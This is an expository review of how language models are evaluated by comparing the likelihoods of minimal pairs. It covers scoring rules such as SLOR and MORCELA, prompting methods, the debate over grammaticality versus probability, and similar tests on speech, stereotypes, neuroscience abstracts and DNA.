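Why would the same correction help one model and hurt another? Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, offer part of an answer. They took 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal, which Americans had rated for acceptability from 1 to 7, and compared the ratings with scores from two families of open models, Pythia and OPT. SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Their formula, MORCELA, has two adjustable numbers, β and γ:

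SLOR = (p − u) ÷ ℓ

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) ÷ ℓ

Here p is the text's log-probability, u is its unigram log-probability, and ℓ is its length in tokens. The two formulas are identical when β = 1 and γ = 0. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated the best β and γ for each model from some of the human ratings and tested them on the rest.

The best β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR subtracts too much for word frequency. The best γ was always positive, which raises the scores of short sentences most and so partly reverses the division by length. The best frequency correction was generally smaller for larger models because they were better at predicting rare words from context. The name of a chemical compound, for example, is rare in general but much less surprising in a scientific article.

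For the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, MORCELA's correlation with human ratings was 0.17 higher than SLOR's and 0.33 higher than the total's. The reported figures imply an increase from about 0.49 under SLOR to 0.66 under MORCELA. The ceiling was 0.86, the correlation between two randomly chosen halves of the human ratings. Most of the improvement came from γ, so SLOR's handling of length was the larger problem.

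These results fit the Romanian ones, where length normalisation made the better-trained model less accurate. RoGPT2 and the small GPT-2 are similar in size (124 million and 109 million parameters), so the difference probably comes from their training. However, Tjuatja and colleagues measured correlations across many different sentences, and a well-made minimal pair already controls for much of what they were correcting. For example, γ cancels out if both sentences have the same length.

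The frequency correction can still change the result for such a pair. Suppose the grammatical sentence has p = −30 and u = −50, and the ungrammatical one has p = −32 and u = −53. The grammatical sentence wins by 2 on the total. SLOR's correction favors the ungrammatical sentence by 3, because its words are rarer, so the ungrammatical sentence wins. With β = 0.5, the correction favors it by only 1.5, and the grammatical sentence wins again.

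### Asking the model instead

All these rules score the text itself. Hu and Levy found in 2023 that this nearly always beat prompting. They tested three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on 390 pairs from BLiMP and 345 from SyntaxGym, another grammar benchmark. One set of prompts asked whether a single sentence was good English, and another included both sentences and asked which was better. Every model that did better than chance was more accurate with both sentences in the prompt. They tried only three prompt wordings for each task and gave the models no worked examples.

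In 2025, Ide, Nishida and colleagues, in *How to Make the Most of LLMs’ Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, ran a larger comparison. They tested nine methods on all of BLiMP and on CLiMP, a Chinese benchmark with 16,000 pairs. They used six models for each language. Half were base models, without post-training, and half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Apart from the total, the mean and PenLP, the main methods were:

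- **Template.** The tester puts each sentence after a statement such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and compares the totals.
- **A or B.** The prompt contains both sentences, and the model must answer with the letter of the acceptable one.
- **Yes or no.** The prompt asks whether a single sentence is acceptable. The score is P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No)), and the sentence with the higher score wins.

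Ide and colleagues wrote five versions of each template and prompt and averaged the results. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models on each benchmark.

| Method | BLiMP: Llama 3 base | BLiMP: Llama 3 instruction-tuned | BLiMP: Qwen2 base | CLiMP: Llama 3 base | CLiMP: Llama 3 instruction-tuned | CLiMP: Qwen2 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 79.6 | 77.1 | 80.4 | 83.2 | 80.4 | 85.4 |
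| Mean per token | 77.1 | 74.8 | 77.7 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 |
| Template | 84.4 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 85.7 | 82.9 | 87.9 |
| A or B | 77.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 77.3 |
| Yes or no | 73.6 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 87.2 |

Dividing the total by the number of tokens lowered every model's accuracy, by 2 to 3 points on BLiMP and 9 to 11 on CLiMP. The template beat the total for every model on both benchmarks, by 0.4 to 6.4 points. The yes-or-no method was the most accurate on BLiMP for five of the six models, but on CLiMP it beat the total for only one. As in Song and colleagues' tests, direct measurement was not always the most accurate, and the best method for English may not be the best for Chinese.

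The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a conclusion about training. Instruction tuning made Llama 3 slightly worse at English grammar when scored by total probability, but improved it by 15 points when scored by the yes-or-no method. Some of that improvement may be in answering questions rather than in grammar, since the base model did worse on yes-or-no questions than when scored by sentence probabilities.

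Ide and colleagues think the template helps by directing the model towards grammar. But *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) found that accuracy on BLiMP rises when acceptable sentences come before the test sentence and falls when unacceptable ones do. The template is itself an acceptable sentence, which might explain part of its benefit. Testing an unrelated grammatical sentence in the same position would help separate the two explanations.

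The yes-or-no method was also the least sensitive to sentence length. Template totals were less accurate when the acceptable sentence had more tokens than the unacceptable one, and template PenLP scores were less accurate when it had fewer. Differences in sentence length had little effect on the yes-or-no score, which always compares the same two words.

On BLiMP, yes-or-no questions worked better for subject-verb agreement and binding, and templates worked better for ellipsis and quantifiers. Ide and colleagues therefore combined the methods by majority vote, and Qwen2 reached 90.2%. They describe this as 1.6 points above humans, but they compare it with the 88.6% scored by individual raters, not the 96.4% scored by the raters' majority vote.

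Some low scores do not depend on the choice of scoring rule. In some BLiMP paradigms, the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, as in "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?". Length and word frequency are practically equal, so the total, the mean and SLOR should nearly always give the same result. Averaged across models and across the template and yes-or-no methods, accuracy was 71.6% on these paradigms and 87.9% on the others. Human accuracy differed much less, at 83.1% and 89.7%.

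### What a report must state

A BLiMP score is hard to reproduce without the scoring rule. For a masked model, the rule includes the temperature and which tokens the tester hid. For a template or prompt, it includes the exact wording. If the rule is SLOR, other researchers also need the source of the word frequencies. Tjuatja and colleagues had Pythia's training text, but for OPT they estimated the frequencies from 100,000 texts generated by the largest OPT model they studied.

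The tokeniser affects any scoring rule that divides by the number of tokens, and the treatment of the start of a text can affect every rule. Kauf and Ivanova used GPT-2's end-of-text marker as the start symbol. Pythia's developers trained it without a start marker, so Tjuatja and colleagues left the first token out of the score. Omitting that token makes no difference if both sentences begin with the same one. But in "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", it removes the difference in probability between "No" and "Most" as opening words. Researchers should also report whether the score includes an end-of-text marker.

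Two sentences rarely tie when their scores keep many decimal places, but ties are more likely when software rounds heavily, and they are certain in the 18 QFrBLiMP pairs whose two sentences are identical. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 pairs right and ties on 20, its accuracy is 90% if ties count as failures, 91% if they count as half and 92% if they count as passes. Code that selects the highest score often returns the first option in a tie, which makes every tie a pass if the acceptable sentence always comes first.

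A report should give the exact version of the model and say whether it is a base or an instruction-tuned model. It should also say whether the tester compressed the model, as Ide and colleagues did by storing each parameter in 4 bits. Even complete details may not be enough to repeat the test if the model runs on a company's servers. OpenAI stopped providing log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

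## Does preferring the grammatical sentence show knowledge of grammar?

Linguists disagree about whether a high score on BLiMP amounts to knowing grammar, because a sentence can be perfectly grammatical and still very improbable.

In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky illustrated the difference with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Hardly anyone would have had a reason to say this before he wrote it, yet English speakers recognise it as well formed and reject the same words in reverse order. He predicted that if someone ranked word sequences of equal length by their statistical resemblance to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list".

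Ungrammatical sentences can also be fairly common. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". People often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb, so the sentence is probably more likely than a correct but unusual one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

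A single probability therefore can't show whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues accept this but explain mathematically why comparing two sentences can still be informative.

### Message and wording

Hu and colleagues imagine that every sentence in a body of text came about in two steps. A writer had a message to express, and then either worded it correctly or made an error. The probability of a sentence s is the sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

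P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every message m and both values of g. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express m. P(g | m) is the probability that they word it correctly, when g is 1, or make an error, when g is 0. P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is exactly the sentence s.

To simplify the sum, they assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages, although they describe the same event. They also assume that writers make errors with a small probability ε, which is about the same for every message, and that the K possible errors for each message are equally likely.

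For a grammatical sentence, one term in the sum outweighs the rest: someone meant its message and worded it correctly. An ungrammatical sentence has no such term, because it isn't the correct wording of anything. It can only come from an error, most likely a single slip in wording a message whose correct form is very similar. This gives:

P(good) ≈ P(m)

P(bad) ≈ P(m) × ε ÷ K

If the two sentences express the same message, P(m) cancels when one line is divided by the other. The good sentence is then K ÷ ε times as probable as the bad one, whatever the message. If writers make an error in 1 sentence out of 100 (ε = 0.01) and there are 20 possible errors (K = 20), the ratio is 2,000, a margin of 7.6 in natural logarithms.

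"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Colorless green ideas sleeps furiously" have the same very improbable message. By this calculation, the margin between them should be the same as for a pair about an everyday topic such as the weather.

Real margins should vary more than this, because some errors are much more common than others. People often make the mistake with "key" and "cabinets", so even a model that had captured English perfectly would give it a smaller margin than a mistake nobody makes.

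### When one message is much more likely

If two sentences express different messages, the probabilities of those messages don't cancel out. Hu and colleagues show this with the eight sentences formed by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. The table uses the error rate from above and invented message probabilities to show how GPT-2 could rank the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" above "The moons emerge".

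| Sentence | Likeliest message | Probability of the message | Probability of the wording | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | One moon emerges | 1 in 1 million | About 1 | 1 in 1 million |
| The moon emerge | One moon emerges | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 billion |
| The moons emerge | Several moons emerge | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 | 1 in 10 billion |

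In this example, people write about one moon 10,000 times as often as about several, and the error reduces the probability by a factor of only 2,000, so the ungrammatical sentence is five times as probable as "The moons emerge". The grammatical sentence is less probable whenever the ungrammatical sentence's message is more than K ÷ ε times as likely as the grammatical sentence's message.

Sentences with similar spelling can have different messages. "The moon emerge" differs from "The moons emerge" by a single letter, but most readers would take it as a slip for "The moon emerges". Hu and colleagues count the first two as a minimal pair because one change separates them. Their formal definition also requires the bad sentence to clearly point to the good one's message, so the pair should probably not qualify.

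Changing only the verb doesn't entirely solve the problem either, because "The moons emerges" could be an error for "The moon emerges" as well as for "The moons emerge". The derivation excludes such cases by assuming that the ungrammatical sentence is never one error away from a message much more likely than the intended one.

Their other example compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The first is grammatical but contains an uncommon name. The second contains an error, but its intended message is probably that some man went himself or some woman went herself, and both messages are far more common. So a model that has learned how "herself" works could still rank the ungrammatical sentence higher. Marvin and Linzen's pair "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here" has the same weakness, because "no" and "most" mean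 different things.

Poor matching can also raise a score. If the grammatical sentence happens to have the more common message, a model that has learned nothing about the grammatical contrast will still tend to pass.

### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 existing pairs in English and Chinese. The English pairs came from BLiMP, SyntaxGym and other collections, including SCaMP, which has both sensible and absurd sentences. The researchers used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for English, and two smaller models for Chinese.

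The first prediction is that the two log-probabilities in a pair are correlated across pairs. If probability depends on the message as well as grammaticality, a pair with a likely grammatical sentence should also have a relatively likely ungrammatical one. If it depended only on grammaticality, all ungrammatical sentences would be about equally improbable. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation in both languages. It was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences were less alike in meaning, as measured by a separate model that represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers.

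This correlation is only modest support for their account. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words and are about equally long, so their probabilities would be correlated even in a model that used only the frequency of each word.

The second prediction is that the margin should correlate with the difference between people's acceptability ratings for the two sentences. These ratings depend on a sentence's plausibility as well as its grammar. In a well-matched pair, both sentences are equally plausible, so the difference in ratings should reflect only the error. The margin should reflect the same error.

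To test this, Hu and colleagues used 1,883 English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. They left out the pairs with the largest differences in wording, such as one that paired a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Native speakers had rated every sentence separately on a seven-point scale. In both languages, pairs with larger margins tended to have larger differences in these ratings.

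They also expected this correlation to weaken as the meanings of the two sentences diverged. It did in English, but the Chinese results showed no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The Chinese pairs varied less in how well their meanings matched, the model that measured Chinese meanings may have been poor, and Chinese speakers' ratings may depend on slightly different things. Dividing the 213 pairs into ten groups by similarity also leaves only about 21 in each, which is too few for a reliable correlation.

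The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not paired, because their messages then vary freely. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from their English datasets and calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An area of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The area never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency such as SLOR. The same models were right about 80% of the time when they compared sentences within pairs.

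The overlap fits Chomsky's remark about the list. But the prediction doesn't specify how poor the separation should be, so a value of 0.6 or 0.9 would have been hard to count against it.

Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that language models almost always write grammatical sentences even though their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences so badly. Their own account suggests that models seldom write an ungrammatical sentence because it is far less probable than the correct version of the same message. A model that generates text from these probabilities makes errors at the rate ε, which can be tiny. The probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences still overlap, because a common message with an error in it can be more probable than a rare message worded correctly.

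### Can a model judge one sentence at a time?

The poor separation matters because people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked both people and three models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models tended to answer "yes" and often changed their answers when asked again, while people's judgments were more accurate and stable.

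Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* by turning the 80 sentences into minimal pairs. Two GPT-3 models chose correctly on all or nearly all of them, except for sentences with one clause embedded in the middle of another, where people also did poorly, scoring 47.1%. The less probable a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the less often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

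Hu and colleagues also disputed some of the labels. For example, 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had counted as ungrammatical. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the exact question people had answered, the two GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this held people and models to different standards. People had judged each sentence by itself, while the models only had to rank two. They argued that needing a comparison already makes the models different from humans, and that if probability reflected grammaticality, some probability cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff they could find classified only about 60% of the sentences correctly.

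The message-and-wording account explains that figure. Messages differ so much in probability that no cutoff would work well, even for a model with a perfect command of grammar. Hu and colleagues add that a test must suit what it tests.

This is a good answer to the claim that poor separation proves a lack of grammatical knowledge, but it is weaker support for the 2024 letter's conclusion that models generalise in a "human-like" way. People can judge a single sentence fairly reliably, and nobody has shown how to do that using only the sentence's probability.

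In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), the critics Leivada, Montero and colleagues then tested what else makes a sentence improbable. They wrote 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending of each in four ways. They measured in eight models how much each change increased surprisal, the negative log-probability.

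| Ending | What changed | Increase in surprisal compared with "water cold" |
|---|---|---|
| cold beer | A less common phrase, with no violation | Smaller in all eight models |
| water cold | Ungrammatical word order | – |
| cold tears | Grammatical but strange in practice | Similar in seven models, larger in one |
| cold laptops | Grammatical but makes no sense | Larger in all eight models |

Leivada and colleagues compare surprisal to a diner's disgusted expression. If dishes differ only in how much salt they contain, the expression is a good sign of too much salt. Otherwise, it might mean too much oregano.

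The experiment confirms that a low probability doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence. Hu and colleagues' account implies the same, since a glass of cold laptops is a very unlikely message. But with minimal pairs, the researcher already knows that only the grammar differs, and tests whether the model's probabilities differ too. They did in this experiment, where "water cold" raised surprisal significantly more than "cold beer" in every model.

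Leivada and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a model may assign a sentence low probability simply because it looks unlike the training text. "Water cold" could be improbable because those two words seldom occur in that order, even if the model has learned nothing general about where adjectives go. Their experiment can't test this, since all its ungrammatical sentences reverse the last two words.

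### A signal inside the model

If a model has learned something about grammar that its probabilities obscure, that knowledge might be visible in its hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a linear probe, a classifier that calculates a score as a weighted sum of these numbers. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made corrupted copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe learned to tell the originals from the copies without using any benchmark sentences or human judgments.

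On BLiMP and two other English benchmarks, the probe separated unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than length-normalised log-probability did. It was worse than log-probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it wasn't just measuring how normal a sentence was. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and benchmark.

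A probe trained on English also worked to some extent in other languages. On single Dutch sentences, using Gemma 2 9B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.73 for the probe and 0.63 for log-probability. On paired Dutch sentences, log-probability was slightly more accurate than the probe, at 86% against 84%. This is expected under the message-and-wording account, because pairing removes most of the variation that makes probability a poor guide to single sentences.

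Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then used the difference between the two averages to classify new sentences. To check that this difference didn't merely reflect probability, they also built the probe from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

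Probes built from linguists' example sentences detected 94% of BLiMP's paradigms in the best model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, and 13% in the smallest. However, Li and Kim counted a paradigm as detected if the probe reliably beat a control by at least five points. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged only about 67% accuracy in English. Judging single sentences with probes was generally less accurate than comparing probabilities within pairs, and the probes missed some contrasts across models.

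These studies weaken a claim by the linguist Roni Katzir that the distinction between grammaticality and likelihood is "entirely foreign" to language models. But finding a signal in the hidden states doesn't prove that the model uses it to predict words, and Li and Kim have not yet established how it relates to sentence structure. Researchers must also supply labelled examples for a probe, so the judgment doesn't come from the model alone.

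Both sides now agree that probability and grammaticality are different. They still disagree about whether consistently preferring the grammatical sentence in well-matched pairs shows that a model has learned a rule of grammar or only which word sequences are familiar.

### Simple rules that also pass

The answer depends partly on whether something simpler than grammar could pick the right sentence in each pair. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) wrote a simple rule for each paradigm in BLiMP and in Zorro, a similar benchmark with a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children. The rules use only surface features, such as whether a certain word is present or where it appears. For example, you can solve one Zorro paradigm by always choosing the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the".

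These rules scored 84.35% on BLiMP, above GPT-2's 81.5%, and 93.97% on Zorro. They were perfect on 14 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms and 14 of Zorro's 23. This is possible because templates give all the pairs in a paradigm essentially the same structure. BLiMP's reflexive pairs, such as those with "themselves" and "herself", have only one earlier noun for the pronoun to match, so a model can pass without working out which of several nouns the pronoun refers to.

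A model without grammar would not necessarily score 84%. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote the rules after seeing the pairs and could use a different rule for each paradigm, whereas a language model gets no such help. They don't claim that models use these rules. The 61% scored by BLiMP's 5-gram model better indicates what a model can achieve from neighbouring words alone.

In four of the six paradigms for subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb, and the 5-gram model does almost as well as the neural networks, so these pairs provide little evidence that the networks know grammar. In the other two, another noun comes between the subject and the verb. The 5-gram model scores far below chance on these and the networks do much better, so the networks must have learned something about more distant words. But the subject is always the first noun in these sentences, so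 a network could prefer the right sentence just by matching the verb to the first noun.

Sentences like Marvin and Linzen's "The farmer that the parents love swims" can rule out that shortcut, because "love" must agree with the second noun and "swims" with the first. Their LSTM did well on "love" but was at chance on "swims", roughly as expected if it made each verb agree with the nearest noun. Newer models may do better, but only sentences of this kind can show whether they do.

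The criticism is strongest for small models. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same child-directed speech used to train BabyBERTa, a small transformer. One used words and the other used only word classes, such as "noun" and "verb". At least one of them beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms and on about a third of BLiMP's.

They recommend using example sentences that linguists published in *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook. This collection, LI-Adger, has 519 sentence types with eight sentences each, and many people have rated how acceptable the sentences are. It covers 255 grammatical phenomena, compared with BLiMP's 67 paradigms. When scored with SLOR on pairs from this collection, a model that used only the previous two words did about as well as BabyBERTa.

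Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also compared scores within sets of eight sentences with the same structure but different words. People's ratings within a set varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by 0.45 to 0.55. They take this as a sign that the models don't judge sentences as people do. But single-sentence scores should vary this way even in a model with perfect grammar, because the eight sentences express different messages.

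Hu and colleagues make the related objection that the pairs in this study are not matched closely enough in meaning, and that the results may therefore underestimate what the models have learned. In contrast, benchmarks made from templates have closely matched sentences but little variety in structure. Pairs that combine the variety of linguists' examples with the close matching of templates would provide better evidence.

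## What besides grammar is tested this way?

Researchers also use likelihood comparison to test models on spoken words, social stereotypes, research findings, genes and everyday events. The two texts in these pairs often differ more than the sentences in a grammar pair, which can be almost identical. Larger differences between the texts give their likelihoods more reasons to differ that are unrelated to the skill being tested.

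### Spoken words and sentences

A speech language model learns from recordings instead of text. A separate program cuts each recording into short frames, often 20 milliseconds long, and assigns each frame one of a fixed set of codes. The model learns to predict the next code, as a text model predicts the next token. Testers usually divide a recording's log-probability by the number of codes because recordings differ in length.

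*The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (Nguyen, de Seyssel et al., 2020) introduced two tests for speech models. sWUGGY pairs a real word with an invented one that sounds like English, such as "brick" and "blick". sBLIMP is a spoken version of BLiMP, with pairs such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat".

An invented word could be improbable just because it contains rare sounds, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the two words in each pair for the frequency of their individual sounds and of neighbouring pairs of sounds. The sWUGGY test set has 20,000 pairs, each spoken by four synthetic voices. For sBLIMP, they generated 63,000 new test pairs with BLiMP's code, leaving out homophones and contrasts that did not work in speech.

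In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) compared their new speech model with earlier ones. The last row of the table shows a text model they trained on transcripts of speech.

| Model | Hours of speech | sWUGGY (%) | sBLIMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM (2021) | 6,000 | 64.8 | 54.2 |
| AudioLM (2023) | 60,000 | 71.5 | 64.7 |
| Moshi (2024), trained only on speech | 7 million | 74.8 | 59.9 |
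| GSLM2, 1.2 billion parameters | 60,000 | 79.3 | 71.8 |
| GSLM2, 6.5 billion parameters | 6 million | 80.7 | 72.9 |
| Text model, 1.2 billion parameters | Transcripts of 60,000 | 83.8 | 71.5 |

The smaller GSLM2 model did as well on sBLIMP as the text model of the same size, but the text model had learned only from transcripts, a small body of text by current standards. On another test of agreement, in which Higuchi and colleagues used words of different frequencies from the training data, the speech model scored 69.9% and the text model scored 85.4%. Equal scores on sBLIMP therefore don't show that the two models have learned the same amount of grammar.

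The figures in the table cover all of sWUGGY, but some researchers report scores only for words that appear in a standard set of training recordings. The speech model in *ZeroSyl* (2026) scored 68.0% on the full test and 78.6% on those words alone.

The recording can also affect the result, because a word sounds slightly different each time someone says it, and a speech model gives each version its own probability. *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (Hopton, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) used 500 synthetic versions of each sentence to estimate a word's probability independently of any one recording. These estimates predicted how much listeners' pupils widened, a sign of mental effort, better than the word probabilities from the recording the listeners heard, though neither predicted it well.

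A model could pass a sWUGGY pair because of the way a synthetic voice pronounces "blick". Using four voices reduces this risk, but each test sentence in sBLIMP has only one voice.

### Sounds that don't fit

The SALMon benchmark (Maimon, Roth and Adi, 2024) keeps the words the same and changes how the recording sounds. Six of its eight tests compare a consistent recording with one in which the speaker, mood, background noise or room acoustics change partway through. The other two test whether the sound fits the words. For example, "I love the smooth sound of a piano" should be more probable with piano music than with construction noise.

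People chose the intended recording between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on the test. The best speech model scored 88.5% when the speaker switched between a man and a woman, compared with 98.6% for people. No model exceeded 59.5% at matching background noise to words, where people scored 95.8%. When Maimon and colleagues transcribed each recording and scored the transcript with a text model, the results were close to chance, so the words alone are not enough to identify the intended recording.

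In several of these tests, the altered recording is two recordings joined together, while the other is an unedited original. A model could pass by giving a low probability to the join, even if it had learned nothing about voices.

A model's codes also limit what it can detect. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on codes that mainly represent the words. Adding codes for voice and other acoustic details raised its SALMon score from 67.3% to 70.1%, but lowered its sWUGGY score from 72.1% to 59.0% and its sBLIMP score from 58.6% to 50.9%, which is almost chance.

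Manakul and colleagues then trained 64 models of different sizes. As the models became better at predicting held-out audio, the typical SALMon score rose only from 68.5% to 70.5%. Scores seemed to be levelling off far below the human average of about 93% across the eight tests.

### Social stereotypes

CrowS-Pairs, which Nikita Nangia and colleagues published in 2020, contains 1,508 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group in the United States, and the other replaces that group with a more advantaged one. An invented example is "Women are bad at maths" and "Men are bad at maths".

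Neither sentence is a correct answer. The benchmark measures how often a model gives the stereotype the higher score, and the ideal result is 50%. But a model that had learned nothing about any social group would also score about 50%.

The words for two groups may differ in frequency, so Nangia and colleagues designed a score for masked models that measures only how likely the shared words are, such as "are bad at maths", given the word that differs. This removes the direct effect of word frequency, but the score can still reflect what people write about most. For example, articles that criticise the stereotype about women and maths also make those words more likely to occur together.

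In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues found problems in many of the pairs. Some did not express a clear or harmful stereotype, while others differed in more than the social group or compared groups that were not real alternatives. For such pairs, a model's preference for one sentence is weak evidence of bias.

### Results of neuroscience experiments

BrainBench compares whole abstracts of scientific papers. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the results in each one but left the background and methods alone.

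An example in the project's instructions changes "enhanced LTP and deficits in LTD" to "impaired LTP and enhanced LTD". LTP is a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons, and LTD is a lasting decrease. The altered abstract had to be false but coherent, so reversing one result often required several edits.

Luo and colleagues compared the mean log-probability per token of the two abstracts. The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, while 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when counting only answers from those who rated their expertise on the topic in the top 20%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, and base models did better than their chat versions. Models were right more often when the difference between the two abstracts' scores was large.

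Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the models did well because they had seen the original abstracts during training. They looked for text that was hard to compress but still very predictable to a model, which is a sign of memorisation. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign, but the abstracts did not. Accuracy was also no higher for papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online before the models' training ended. A small model trained only on neuroscience papers, without the test articles, still did better than the experts.

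Two results suggest that the models used information about the particular study and did not just notice that the altered sentences sounded odd. The models did much worse when they received only the sentences with the changed results. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced some of the surrounding sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield.

The background facts in an abstract may hint at the result, because scientists write the abstract after they know their results and may choose facts that lead up to them. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise the published result in a finished abstract. Predicting the result from a plan written before the experiment could be harder.

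The models and the experts also found different abstracts difficult. The correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models.

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, tested whether models need to read text in the normal direction to do well. They trained versions of GPT-2 on 20 years of neuroscience papers, either as written or reversed letter by letter. The models trained on reversed text were tested on reversed abstracts and were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest models of both kinds did better than human experts. Luo and colleagues concluded that good performance on language tasks is not evidence of human-like processing.

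The models trained on reversed text also seemed to agree less with people about which abstracts were difficult, but that experiment had used different tokenisers for the two directions and omitted the start marker. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) corrected these problems and reversed the order of the tokens instead of the letters. Accuracy again did not differ significantly between the two directions, and this time neither did agreement with people.

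They also proved that the chain rule gives a text the same probability whether one multiplies its token probabilities from left to right or from right to left. A forward and a backward model that had both learned the patterns in the papers perfectly would therefore have the same margins, which makes the similar accuracy less surprising. The similar accuracy shows that the task doesn't require normal reading order, but it is weak evidence of how a model trained on normal text processes that text.

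### Genes and proteins

Biologists can write DNA as a string of four letters and a protein as a string of amino acids, its chemical building blocks. A biological language model learns to predict the letters or amino acids in natural sequences. Evolution tends to remove sequences that don't work, so the model should assign a sequence a lower probability after a harmful mutation. Researchers use these probabilities to help design antibodies and to predict the effects of mutations.

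Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*, tested this idea on engineered DNA. For a cell to make a protein from a gene, the parts of the gene must be in the right order. In human and yeast cells, the order is:

1. the promoter, where the cell begins copying the gene
2. the start codon, which marks where the protein begins
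3. the coding sequence, which specifies most of the protein
4. the stop codon, which marks where the protein ends
5. the terminator, where copying stops.

Jiang and colleagues took sequences with highly active promoters and moved one part to a position where the gene could no longer work. For example, they put the terminator before the coding sequence. Each mutant has the same parts as the original, and so the same length. They inferred from the order of the parts that the mutants would fail, and did not test them in cells.

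They also scored the models differently from most of the benchmarks above. A model passed a type of mutation if it gave the mutants a significantly lower log-probability on average than the originals. With 1,500 original sequences in each dataset, even a small average difference can be statistically significant, so a model could pass while getting many individual pairs wrong. Still, nine of the 12 main models passed fewer than half of the mutation types in at least one dataset.

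Accuracy fell sharply when the original sequence was improbable. In one set of bacterial genes with random promoters, the model NT-2.5B-MS failed almost completely on sequences with a log-probability score below −27, but detected well over 80% of the mutation types in sequences scoring above −22. Models also did worse on mutations that disrupted more steps in making the protein, although these should have been easier to recognise as harmful.

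Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models recognise what natural genes look like but have not learned how genes work. But in Hu and colleagues' account of grammar, the difference in likelihood between paired sentences should not depend on how unusual the message is. Even so, text models did somewhat worse on unusually worded sentences in MultiBLiMP, too.

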